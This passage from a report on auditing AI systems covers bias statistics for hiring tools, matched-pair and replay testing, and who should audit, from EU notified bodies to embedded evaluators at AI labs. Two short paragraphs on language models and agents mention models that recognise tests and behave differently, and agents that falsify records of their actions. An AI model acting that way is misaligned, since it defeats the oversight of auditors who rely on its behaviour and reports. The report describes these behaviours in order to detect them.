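Even with 500 people per group, the interval includes 0.80. The auditor can conclude that the tool selects men and women at different rates, but not that the true ratio is below 0.80. At these rates, the auditor would need about 3,000 people per group for the interval to exclude 0.80. A criterion should therefore specify whether the observed ratio has to reach 0.80 or the auditor also has to account for sampling error.

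Relying only on whether the ratio is below 0.80 causes mistakes in both directions, as *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed for a range of pass rates. If the hotel group's true rate were 26% for both sexes, roughly half of all samples with 50 people per group would still produce a ratio below 0.80 for one sex or the other. With 500 per group, about 4% would. The four-fifths rule and significance tests can also disagree, as they did in *Bazile v. City of Houston*, a court case about promotions. According to DCI Consulting's *Adverse Impact Analyses in Bazile V. City of Houston*, the whole selection process violated the four-fifths rule, but no significance test found a significant difference.

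Testing more groups produces more false alarms. New York's 14 combined groups require 13 comparisons with the group that has the highest selection rate. If those comparisons were independent, an auditor of an unbiased tool would have a 49% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5% level. The auditor should set a stricter level for each comparison or repeat a surprising result on new data. DCWP has not set a requirement for statistical significance.

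### The auditee's answer and the report

Before publishing, the auditor sends the calculations to the auditee, which may know something that changes their meaning. The hotel group could answer that men and women applied for different jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen jobs | 126 of 350 (36%) | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| Reception jobs | 24 of 150 (16%) | 56 of 350 (16%) |
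| All jobs | 150 of 500 (30%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

The selection rates are equal within each kind of job, and the overall gap arises because more women applied for the jobs that were harder to get. The auditor should check this against the original applications and then ask who decided which job each applicant was considered for. If the applicants chose, this is a good explanation for the gap. If the software steered women towards reception jobs, the auditor should investigate the steering.

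If a plaintiff shows that a selection procedure has a disparate impact under Title VII, a US employer can also defend the procedure by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An auditor should record this evidence separately from the ratio, because it may justify the procedure but does not change the size of the gap.

The finding in the hotel group's report could read: "Version 4.1 selected 30% of men and 22% of women, an impact ratio of 0.73 (95% interval 0.59 to 0.91). The observed ratio is below the 0.80 criterion. Selection rates for men and women were equal within kitchen jobs and within reception jobs. Applicants chose which job to apply for." The report should also list the people left out of the calculation, any data the auditor requested but did not get, and the auditee's objections in its own words.

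### What the impact ratio leaves out

A tool that picked candidates at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, so the ratio doesn't show whether a tool chose good candidates. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that the metric is attractive because an employer can calculate it without knowing who was qualified. To test accuracy, an auditor could ask experienced recruiters to grade a random sample of CVs from both sides of the cut-off without seeing the tool's scores.

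The problem is worse when the data are random too. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of the audit reports they collected used test data, and some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function. An audit of random scores will usually find little difference between large groups, even if the real tool produces a large one.

New York's audit covers race and sex but not disability or age. It also leaves out people who never applied. An employer can use software to search a CV database and decide whom to invite to apply, and DCWP does not require a bias audit of that use. If the software rarely invites older women, those it passes over will not appear in the selection rates. The auditor can look for this by comparing the applicants with the local labour force.

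*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from 2017 to 2022. Analysts shortlisted women at lower rates than men for some types of job, although women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, they shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, a ratio of 0.79. For full-time jobs the ratio was 0.76. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people that age made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The platform may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

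The gap in shortlisting between men and women also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit's conclusion would have depended on the year. The exact significance levels may be inaccurate because the same person can appear in many pairings, while ordinary tests treat each entry as independent. The audit could not compare equally qualified people because the data included no skills or work experience.

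#### Missing demographic data

Many applicants do not state their race or sex. In 83% of the New York audits, some of this information was missing, and several audits lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. If a group has A known applicants, of whom the tool selected S, and x applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

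S / (A + x) and (S + x) / (A + x).

Suppose another 100 people applied to the hotel group without giving their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected all 100, the rate for women would be 110/600 (18.3%). If it rejected none, the rate would be 210/600 (35%). With the rate for men still at 30%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.17.

Among New York audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown sex or race, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80 under this extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. Auditors can narrow the range by finding out how many of these applicants the tool selected. If the hotel group's tool selected 25 of the 100, and the rate for men is still held at 30%, the range for the ratio shrinks to between 0.64 and 0.86. DCWP does not allow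 auditors to guess people's sex or race from their names.

#### Pooled results

Pooling data from several employers can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose an employer's tool selects 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50. Other employers contribute data on 900 men and 900 women, and their tools select 270 of each. The pooled ratio is 285/300, or 0.95, and New York's rules allow the first employer to publish it. The audits that Gerchick and colleagues read often omitted how much of the data came from the employer that posted them. A better rule would require each employer to publish its own ratio, with the uncertainty in that ratio, next to the pooled one.

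### Matched pairs from outside

A regulator, journalist or equality body can test a hiring system without the employer's records by sending in pairs of applications that differ in only one characteristic. Economists used this method long before AI screened CVs. In a field experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan randomly assigned names to fictitious CVs and found that those with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names.

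Suppose a regulator sends the hotel group 400 pairs, each with a man's name on one CV and a woman's name on the other. The software selects both in 100 pairs and neither in 258. It selects only the man in 30 pairs and only the woman in 12. Pairs with the same result provide no evidence of different treatment, so the test uses the other 42:

z = (30 − 12) / √(30 + 12) = 2.8.

The difference between the overall rates, 32.5% for men and 28% for women, is significant at the 5% level. Two unrelated samples of 400 with those rates would give a z of only 1.4. Pairing makes the test more sensitive because both applicants in each pair have the same qualifications. It also avoids missing demographic data, because the tester chose the names.

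The tester should randomise which CV goes first and vary the layout, so that the system does not discard the second CV as a duplicate. Each pair tests only the characteristic that the tester changed. A tool that treats Peter and Petra equally may still penalise a gap for childcare, so testing for that needs separate pairs. The tester can use the same method for disability, for example by adding membership of a disabled students' society to one CV and of a chess club to the other.

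From outside, the tester usually sees only whether an applicant got an interview. If the results differ, the cause could be the tool or a recruiter. The tester then needs access to the employer's records or a test account to find out which.

### Replaying logged cases

With a test account, the auditor can resubmit old applications and compare the new scores with the recorded ones. If 291 of 300 scores match and the other nine all date from the same week in March, somebody probably changed the tool without recording it.

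The auditor can then alter the replayed cases. Removing a career break from a rejected CV shows whether the break affected the score. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this approach to individual decisions and makes applicants' race and sex available to the audit but not to the scoring software. It treats the results as evidence for a human reviewer to weigh. A changed score helps the reviewer choose which cases to read, but it does not prove unlawful treatment, since some jobs need recent experience.

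#### Checking that evidence is genuine

Replay also helps to confirm that the auditee has supplied real records, because invented scores are unlikely to match the tool's output. The auditor should also trace a few cases in both directions, checking that applicants with confirmation emails appear in the file, which can reveal missing people, and that people in the file have original CVs, which can reveal invented ones. Where possible, the auditor should watch an employee extract the data and record each file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone later alters the file but cannot show whether the data were true to begin with.

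Simple arithmetic catches some errors. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which the selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants and selections beside them. The worked example in New York's own rules has a similar error. One table shows that the tool selected 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants. Another table lists Hispanic men and women separately, and they add up to 395 applicants and 172 selections. The first table has 13 more applicants but 32 more selections, so the extra applicants cannot explain the difference. Using the second table's totals would lower the impact ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.97 to 0.84.

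### Whether human reviewers correct the system

Recruiters at the logistics company never open a CV that scores 70 or less, so the company cannot rely on them to catch the tool's wrongful rejections. Nobody reviewed the CVs of the 1,700 women who fell short. Barcelona Activa's analysts do review the profiles that the platform returns, but they keep no record of their reasons, their search terms or whether they filtered candidates by sex and age, which the platform allows. Galdón-Clavell could not separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the pool of candidates.

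The rate at which reviewers overrule the tool is weak evidence on its own. A rate of 2% could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that the reviewers approve whatever it recommends. A better test is to add cases with known answers to the reviewers' normal work. Suppose the auditor prepares 60 CVs of qualified people and has the tool recommend rejecting them all. Reviewers who don't see the recommendation accept 48 of the 60, while a similar group who see it accept only 21. This suggests that the reviewers can spot good candidates but that the tool's advice is changing their decisions.

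The test should also include correct recommendations, since reviewers who overrule everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The auditor should randomly assign reviewers to the two groups and compare how long they spend on each file. The employer should tell staff in advance that it runs such tests, and must remove the invented cases before they can affect real applicants.

### Faults between components

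The logistics company's scoring model passed the name test, but the system as a whole missed the 0.80 criterion. Suppose the cause is the file converter, which loses the work history from two-column CVs, and that 10% of men and 35% of women send such CVs. The scoring model passes 22% of intact CVs and 2% of damaged ones, regardless of the applicant's sex. The pass rates are then

men: 0.90 × 22% + 0.10 × 2% = 20%
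women: 0.65 × 22% + 0.35 × 2% = 15%.

This produces the company's impact ratio of 0.75 even though the model treats the same text the same way whether it comes from a man or a woman. An auditor who tested the model only with clean text would miss the cause, but would find it quickly by comparing the original CVs with the extracted text.

Davis and colleagues call these checks "system integration audits" in their August 2026 review. The 58 documents they reviewed covered three places where faults can arise.

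| Where parts meet | Possible fault in a hiring tool | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Between components of one system | The converter drops text before scoring | Compare original and extracted text |
| Between the system and its surroundings | Recruiters read a ranking as a pass mark | Watch recruiters work and add test cases |
| Between two AI systems | An updated general-purpose model writes shorter CV summaries, and the scoring model marks them down | Replay the same CVs before and after the update |

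Few of the documents measured what happens at these points. Technical performance was the most common subject, at 69.0%. Only six (10.3%) assessed compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work. Five (8.6%) assessed completeness, such as whether all the necessary data reach the model, and four (6.9%) assessed whether anyone had clear authority to oversee the system. Some documents claimed to audit a system but measured only the model.

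Outside suppliers took part in 25.9% of the audits described. This makes auditing harder because a fault between two companies' products may be invisible to either company alone. Fewer than 5% of the documents referred to an established standard or certification. Healthcare was the most common field, at 34.5%, while hiring accounted for 12.1%. These figures describe the literature, which is mostly academic papers in English. They show that auditors have few ready-made methods for faults between products, but they don't measure how often those faults occur in working systems.

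### Language models and agents

A tool built on a language model may score the same CV differently each time, so the auditor needs a baseline from repeated runs. If the verdict changes in 6% of cases when the auditor submits an identical CV twice, a change in 7% of cases after swapping the name is little evidence of bias. A consistent shift against women's names would be stronger evidence.

Repeating a test is no substitute for using more CVs. Suppose the average effect of changing the name differs between CVs with a standard deviation of 6 points, and repeated runs on the same pair add random variation of 8 points. With m pairs and k runs of each, the standard error of the average effect is

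√(6²/m + 8²/(mk)).

Running 100 pairs once gives a standard error of 1.0 point. Running each of those pairs ten times reduces it to 0.65, but using the same 1,000 runs to test 1,000 different pairs reduces it to 0.32. A few repeats are still needed to measure how consistent the tool is, which matters to an applicant who gets only one try.

The provider of the underlying model can also change it during the audit. The auditor should record the exact model version, the instructions given to it, its settings and the date, and run a fixed set of CVs at the beginning and end. If their scores shift by more than the normal variation between repeated runs, the results from the two periods should not be combined. An employer may have little control over such changes. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning,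 which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts.

Some models can recognise a test, so the test cases should look like ordinary work. They should use the same instructions, file formats and account type as real applications, with no obviously invented names or repeated templates. The auditor can then compare the results with the logs. If the tool passed 22% of women's CVs in real use but passes 29% of the same CVs in the test account, the two environments differ. The provider may have connected the auditor to another version, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Replaying the CVs through the employer's live system, without sending the output to recruiters, would help show which explanation is right.

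AI agents need broader tests because they carry out a series of actions and could treat people differently at any step. A recruitment agent, for example, might search for candidates, read their CVs, write to them and arrange interviews. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models' decisions examine consequential settings such as hiring and child protection, and instead looks for disparities across everyday activities. For the recruitment agent, this would mean also checking the tone of its emails and the interview times it offers, neither of which affects a selection rate.

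The auditor should judge an agent by what it did rather than by what it reports, because agents can falsify their records, as some did in the OpenAI incident. If a recruitment agent reports that it sent 50 interview invitations, the auditor should count the invitations sent on the mail server.

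## Who should carry out the audit

Any auditor given the same figures would calculate an impact ratio of 0.73 for the hotel group. But the auditor also chooses which period to examine, whether to accept the explanation about kitchen and reception jobs, and how to word the finding. An auditor who wants the hotel group to hire them again next year has a reason to make those choices in its favour. A regulator doesn't have that incentive, but it may not have staff who can read the tool's code.

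### Four arrangements

| Who audits | Independence | Access | Skill | Cost | Liability for a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | None | Complete | Knows the product, but perhaps not auditing | Lowest | The company answers for a false declaration |
| An auditor the company hires | Weak, because the client can go elsewhere | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely | A market fee, paid by the company | Mainly to the client, often up to a contractual limit |
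| An accredited or publicly appointed auditor | Stronger, especially if someone else chooses and pays | Whatever the law or the appointment guarantees | Checked in advance | The fee, plus accreditation or tendering | Can lose its status; may have to carry insurance |
| The regulator | Strongest towards the company, but open to political pressure | Legal powers | Hard to recruit, but useful across many cases | Public budget or a levy on industry | Courts can overturn its decisions |

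The third row combines accreditation, which shows that an auditor is competent, with public appointment, which takes the choice of auditor away from the company. These safeguards often come separately. An EU notified body, for example, has a state's approval, but the provider chooses which one to use and pays its fee. New York's Local Law 144 requires neither safeguard. The employer chooses the auditor, who needs no licence but must have no financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor and must not have helped to develop or use the tool.

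Liability can make up for some lack of independence, because an auditor who has to pay for mistakes will try to avoid them. But contracts usually limit what the auditor owes the client, and rejected applicants have no contract with the auditor. If the hotel group relied on a careless audit and a court later found discrimination, the hotel group would pay the damages and might recover little more than the audit fee.

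### Matching the auditor to the audit

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) studied how other industries divide audits between public and private bodies in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Their nine cases, mostly American, were aircraft certification, the authorisation of radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. They treated developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it as separate tasks, since different bodies can do each one. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check only the auditors.

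From these cases, the researchers drew a three-step logic for choosing an auditor, starting with how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the product could seriously harm outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, the company's claims are expensive to verify, or the evidence is sensitive. The more critical the audit, the stronger the case for a public body or an auditor it appoints. Auditors chosen by the company are suitable only if the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

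The next step is to consider efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could acquire them at reasonable cost. The need for a large number of audits is a reason to use private firms, because a public body cannot easily expand to do them all. The last step is to choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit the answers from the earlier steps. The table applies these steps to three systems.

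| | Hiring tool | Software that reads medical scans | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How critical is the audit? | Moderately: unfair rejection is serious, but the risk is familiar and selection rates are cheap to check | Highly: a missed tumour can kill, and checking accuracy takes clinical evidence | Highly, for dangerous capabilities: the risks are uncertain, and test results could help attackers |
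| Who can do it efficiently? | Private auditors, because thousands of employers need similar calculations | Specialist bodies with clinical and software staff | Few people outside the developers, but there are also few models to audit |
| Which auditor fits? | A private auditor assigned by the regulator, which rechecks a sample | The regulator, or a body that the state has designated | The regulator or its appointees for tests that need a model's internals; supervised private auditors for the rest |

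The last column follows the paper's recommendations that private auditors carry out governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public oversight, and that public bodies be directly involved in the critical tests that need deeper access. The hiring column applies the same reasoning to hiring tools, because the paper doesn't cover products built on models. The answer for hiring would also change if hundreds of employers in one city used the same tool. A wrongful rejection would then do more harm, because the applicant would face the same tool at the next employer. The regulator could appoint one auditor to examine the shared tool thoroughly and leave private auditors to calculate each employer's selection rates.

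Stein and colleagues ranked the nine regimes on rough indicators, such as the length of the relevant ISO standards for how well an industry understands its risks, and found that public bodies did more where audits were more critical. They did not measure whether the audits worked, but assumed, from earlier theory, that a regime works when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's conditions. Aviation shows why that assumption needs testing. It is among the industries with the most public involvement, yet the American regulator had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Matching auditors to industry conditions is a good way to organise the choice of auditor, but evidence that one kind of auditor reports more truthfully than another has to come from elsewhere.

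### When the EU requires an outsider

The EU AI Act usually makes the provider of a high-risk system responsible for assessing it. A firm that sells a hiring tool, for example, will follow a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares the tool's technical documentation with the requirements for the system, and confirms that it designed and monitors the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. No outsider has to read the documentation unless an authority asks for it.

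For biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, the provider can use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has formally recognised as a way to meet the law) or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. If police or migration authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

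AI in a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure. EU medical device law already requires a notified body, an independent assessor, to assess software that helps doctors make a diagnosis, unless it is in the lowest risk class. From August 2028 that assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. Manufacturers can certify devices in the lowest class themselves, and the AI in those devices does not count as high-risk merely because it is part of a medical device. An inspector should check the risk class first, because a manufacturer that set it too low would have avoided both the outside assessment and the AI Act duties that would have followed.

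#### Notified bodies

An organisation applies to a national authority to become a notified body, normally with an accreditation certificate. The authority checks the application and notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it isn't. The requirements cover independence, competence, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity, according to DATUREX's *Recital 126*. A notified body may not help design the systems it assesses or advise their providers, and it must carry liability insurance unless the state accepts the liability.

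The article reproduced in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the notified bodies and the activities each may carry out. That list is the only authoritative count, and any total would need to be broken down by activity, because a body designated for medical software cannot necessarily assess face recognition. The number for AI in late 2026 is probably small, because member states were late in setting up their conformity assessment frameworks, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some states were behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies for medical devices.

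Delays in harmonised standards make a shortage of notified bodies worse. Without a harmonised standard to apply, a provider of biometric software cannot use internal control and has to wait for a notified body.

### What an ISO certificate shows

Suppliers will offer regulators and customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 long before the high-risk duties apply. This standard, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess risks and impacts, choose safeguards, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. A certifier examines documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

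A valid certificate shows only that the certifier found such a system in place, within a stated scope, on the dates of the visits, not that any product is accurate or fair. The provider of the logistics company's hiring tool could hold one even if the tool passed women at 0.75 times the rate for men, as long as the provider had a procedure for testing bias and followed it. The certificate also gives no presumption that a product complies with the EU AI Act, because only harmonised standards do that.

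The regulator should first check the certificate's scope, because a company with offices in five countries can certify the management system of just one office or product line. The regulator should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the safeguards the company adopted or left out and its reasons. If the company left out the safeguards on data quality, the certificate adds little to an inquiry into a biased training set.

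ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, which bars those bodies from advising on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including what the audit team must know and how the certifier calculates the time an audit needs. Without a minimum audit time, a certifier could win clients by offering very short audits. Under both standards, however, the audited company still pays the certifier and can move to a more lenient one when its certificate expires.

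### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether that matters comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator.

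The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI audits. The regulator certified audit teams every two years and limited each to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

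The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them (233, according to 3ie, which helped to fund the study) to a new system in which each plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency checked a random 20% of the audits by visiting the plants unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measuring the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these checks.

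Near the end of the second year, the researchers ordered the same unannounced checks at a sample of plants still under the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 23 percentage points lower, a fall of about 80% |
| Auditors' readings compared with back-checks | 0.30 standard deviations too low on average | Reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher than under the old system, relative to back-checks |
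| Pollution six months after the last audit | Baseline for comparison | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Under the old system, many false readings were just below the legal limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously good ones. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where they were randomly assigned and centrally paid. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator had accurate readings.

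#### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. A regulator that copied only the central fund could not expect the same fall in false reports. The researchers also caution that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

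Audits of hiring tools resemble the Gujarat audits in that the auditor reports a number, often against a threshold, and a second auditor can repeat the measurement. Repeating it is easier than at a factory, because last year's applications stay the same while emissions vary from day to day. The second auditor would have to get the records from the employer's system, though, in case the first auditor's file was incomplete.

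Suppose a city has 300 employers that need a yearly audit, at $12,000 each, and a back-check costs $5,000. Auditing everyone costs $3.6 million and checking 20% of the audits adds $300,000, so a levy of $13,000 per employer would pay for both. An auditor with 15 clients would have a

1 − 0.8¹⁵ = 96%

chance of at least one back-check. Someone who falsified every report would almost certainly face one on a false report. Someone who falsified a single report would have a 20% chance, so the penalty for that one would need to be severe.

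The comparison is weaker in other respects. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and plant operators knew it often imposed penalties. New York sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer there has less to gain from a falsified ratio and less reason to improve after an honest one. For many of the most serious risks from general-purpose models, auditors have no agreed measurement that a back-check could repeat. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and choosing one of three firms at random does little for independence if all three want future work from the same developer. The experiment's support for central payment, random assignment and back-checks is strongest for routine audits with a clear criterion.

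#### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a large-scale test of a more conventional solution. Companies that run online platforms or search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses the auditor, but the auditor must not have sold it other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months and may not do so for the next 12. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and a company may not use the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. If the report is not fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't.

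Platforms published the first reports in November 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work and reached adverse conclusions about several well-known platforms. Auditors paid by the company they audit are therefore willing to report breaches, at least when the report will be public and the regulator will read it. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator had largely stopped reviewing reports it believed were false.

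The reports cannot show how many breaches the auditors missed, because nobody routinely repeats their work. An auditor has more room to be lenient where the law is vague. It is easy to check whether a platform has published a contact address, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether its measures against systemic risks are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act also requires. The Commission's investigations can serve as occasional back-checks. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. Comparing such decisions with what the platform's auditors concluded about the same duties would be the nearest European equivalent to the Gujarat test, although the Commission does not choose its cases at random.

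### Embedded assessors

In 2026, companies began inviting outsiders to work inside their offices to evaluate the most capable models. The main argument for this is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Some risks also depend on a company's monitoring and internal rules, which an outsider with an ordinary user's account cannot see.

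According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), outside evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessors do.

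Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access limited to an agreed scope.

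| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people; described as ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, and selected internal tests |
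| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Redaction | Sensitive information in preset categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Both assessors of OpenAI in the table can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which access requests OpenAI declined. It takes no fee, although OpenAI pays for the computing power. The complete report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but is not a regulator.

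Information from employees is harder to use. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research as explaining that it cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee who knows about a hidden problem is most useful when the company would rather not confirm it.

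Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, because it will analyse the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent audit.

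#### What closer access has produced

METR's record at Anthropic shows that an assessor can publicly criticise the company that invited it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR had access to non-public material and found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since.

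In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for Anthropic's models as of 15 July. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published a longer assessment on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but readers could check much less of its reasoning. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. It could redact any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the preset categories in the October announcement. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and published a table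 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Companies do not always redact this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The speed at which AI is accelerating a company's own research may be more commercially sensitive than the subjects of that earlier report.

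#### Access and dependence

Some critics think the assessors still see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

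Others think the assessors are too close to the company. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

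METR's published criticisms are good evidence that friendly ties have not kept it from speaking up, though they cannot show what it might have left out. The complaint about revocable authority is stronger. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but those examiners work for a public authority, and a bank that dislikes their findings cannot remove them. An embedded assessor has no such protection, even if it takes no fee.

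Under the three-step logic, these auditors do work critical enough to need a public body or its appointees, yet the company being audited chooses them. A regulator could keep their access and reduce their dependence on the company by choosing the assessors itself, appointing them for a fixed period, and receiving the full report before the company redacts the public version. In the EU, Article 92 provides a legal basis for part of this by allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts. Anthropic has set a target date of 15 December 2026 for its own proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

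### Proposals in the United States

American developers accept outside assessment of their most capable models mainly by choice. Anthropic and other companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026. A company that dropped its assessor would break that pledge but would not necessarily break the law.

On 24 September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the board would evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The Senate had not scheduled a committee vote by 8 October. If Congress does not pass the bill before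 its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey first introduced in 2024, comes closer to requiring audits of ordinary systems. It would have independent auditors examine software used for decisions such as hiring or lending where it could plausibly cause harm. A draft in the House of Representatives would instead block state laws on AI development for three years. It would leave intact the states' authority over how people use AI, so New York's audits of hiring tools would probably continue.

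An American safety board would also have difficulty staying independent of the president. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. A president who disliked an audit of a favoured company could replace the officials responsible for the audit. Congress could still make interference harder to hide, for example by requiring the board to assign auditors at random and to publish each auditor's original conclusions alongside its own decision.

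## How regulators check compliance and act on failures

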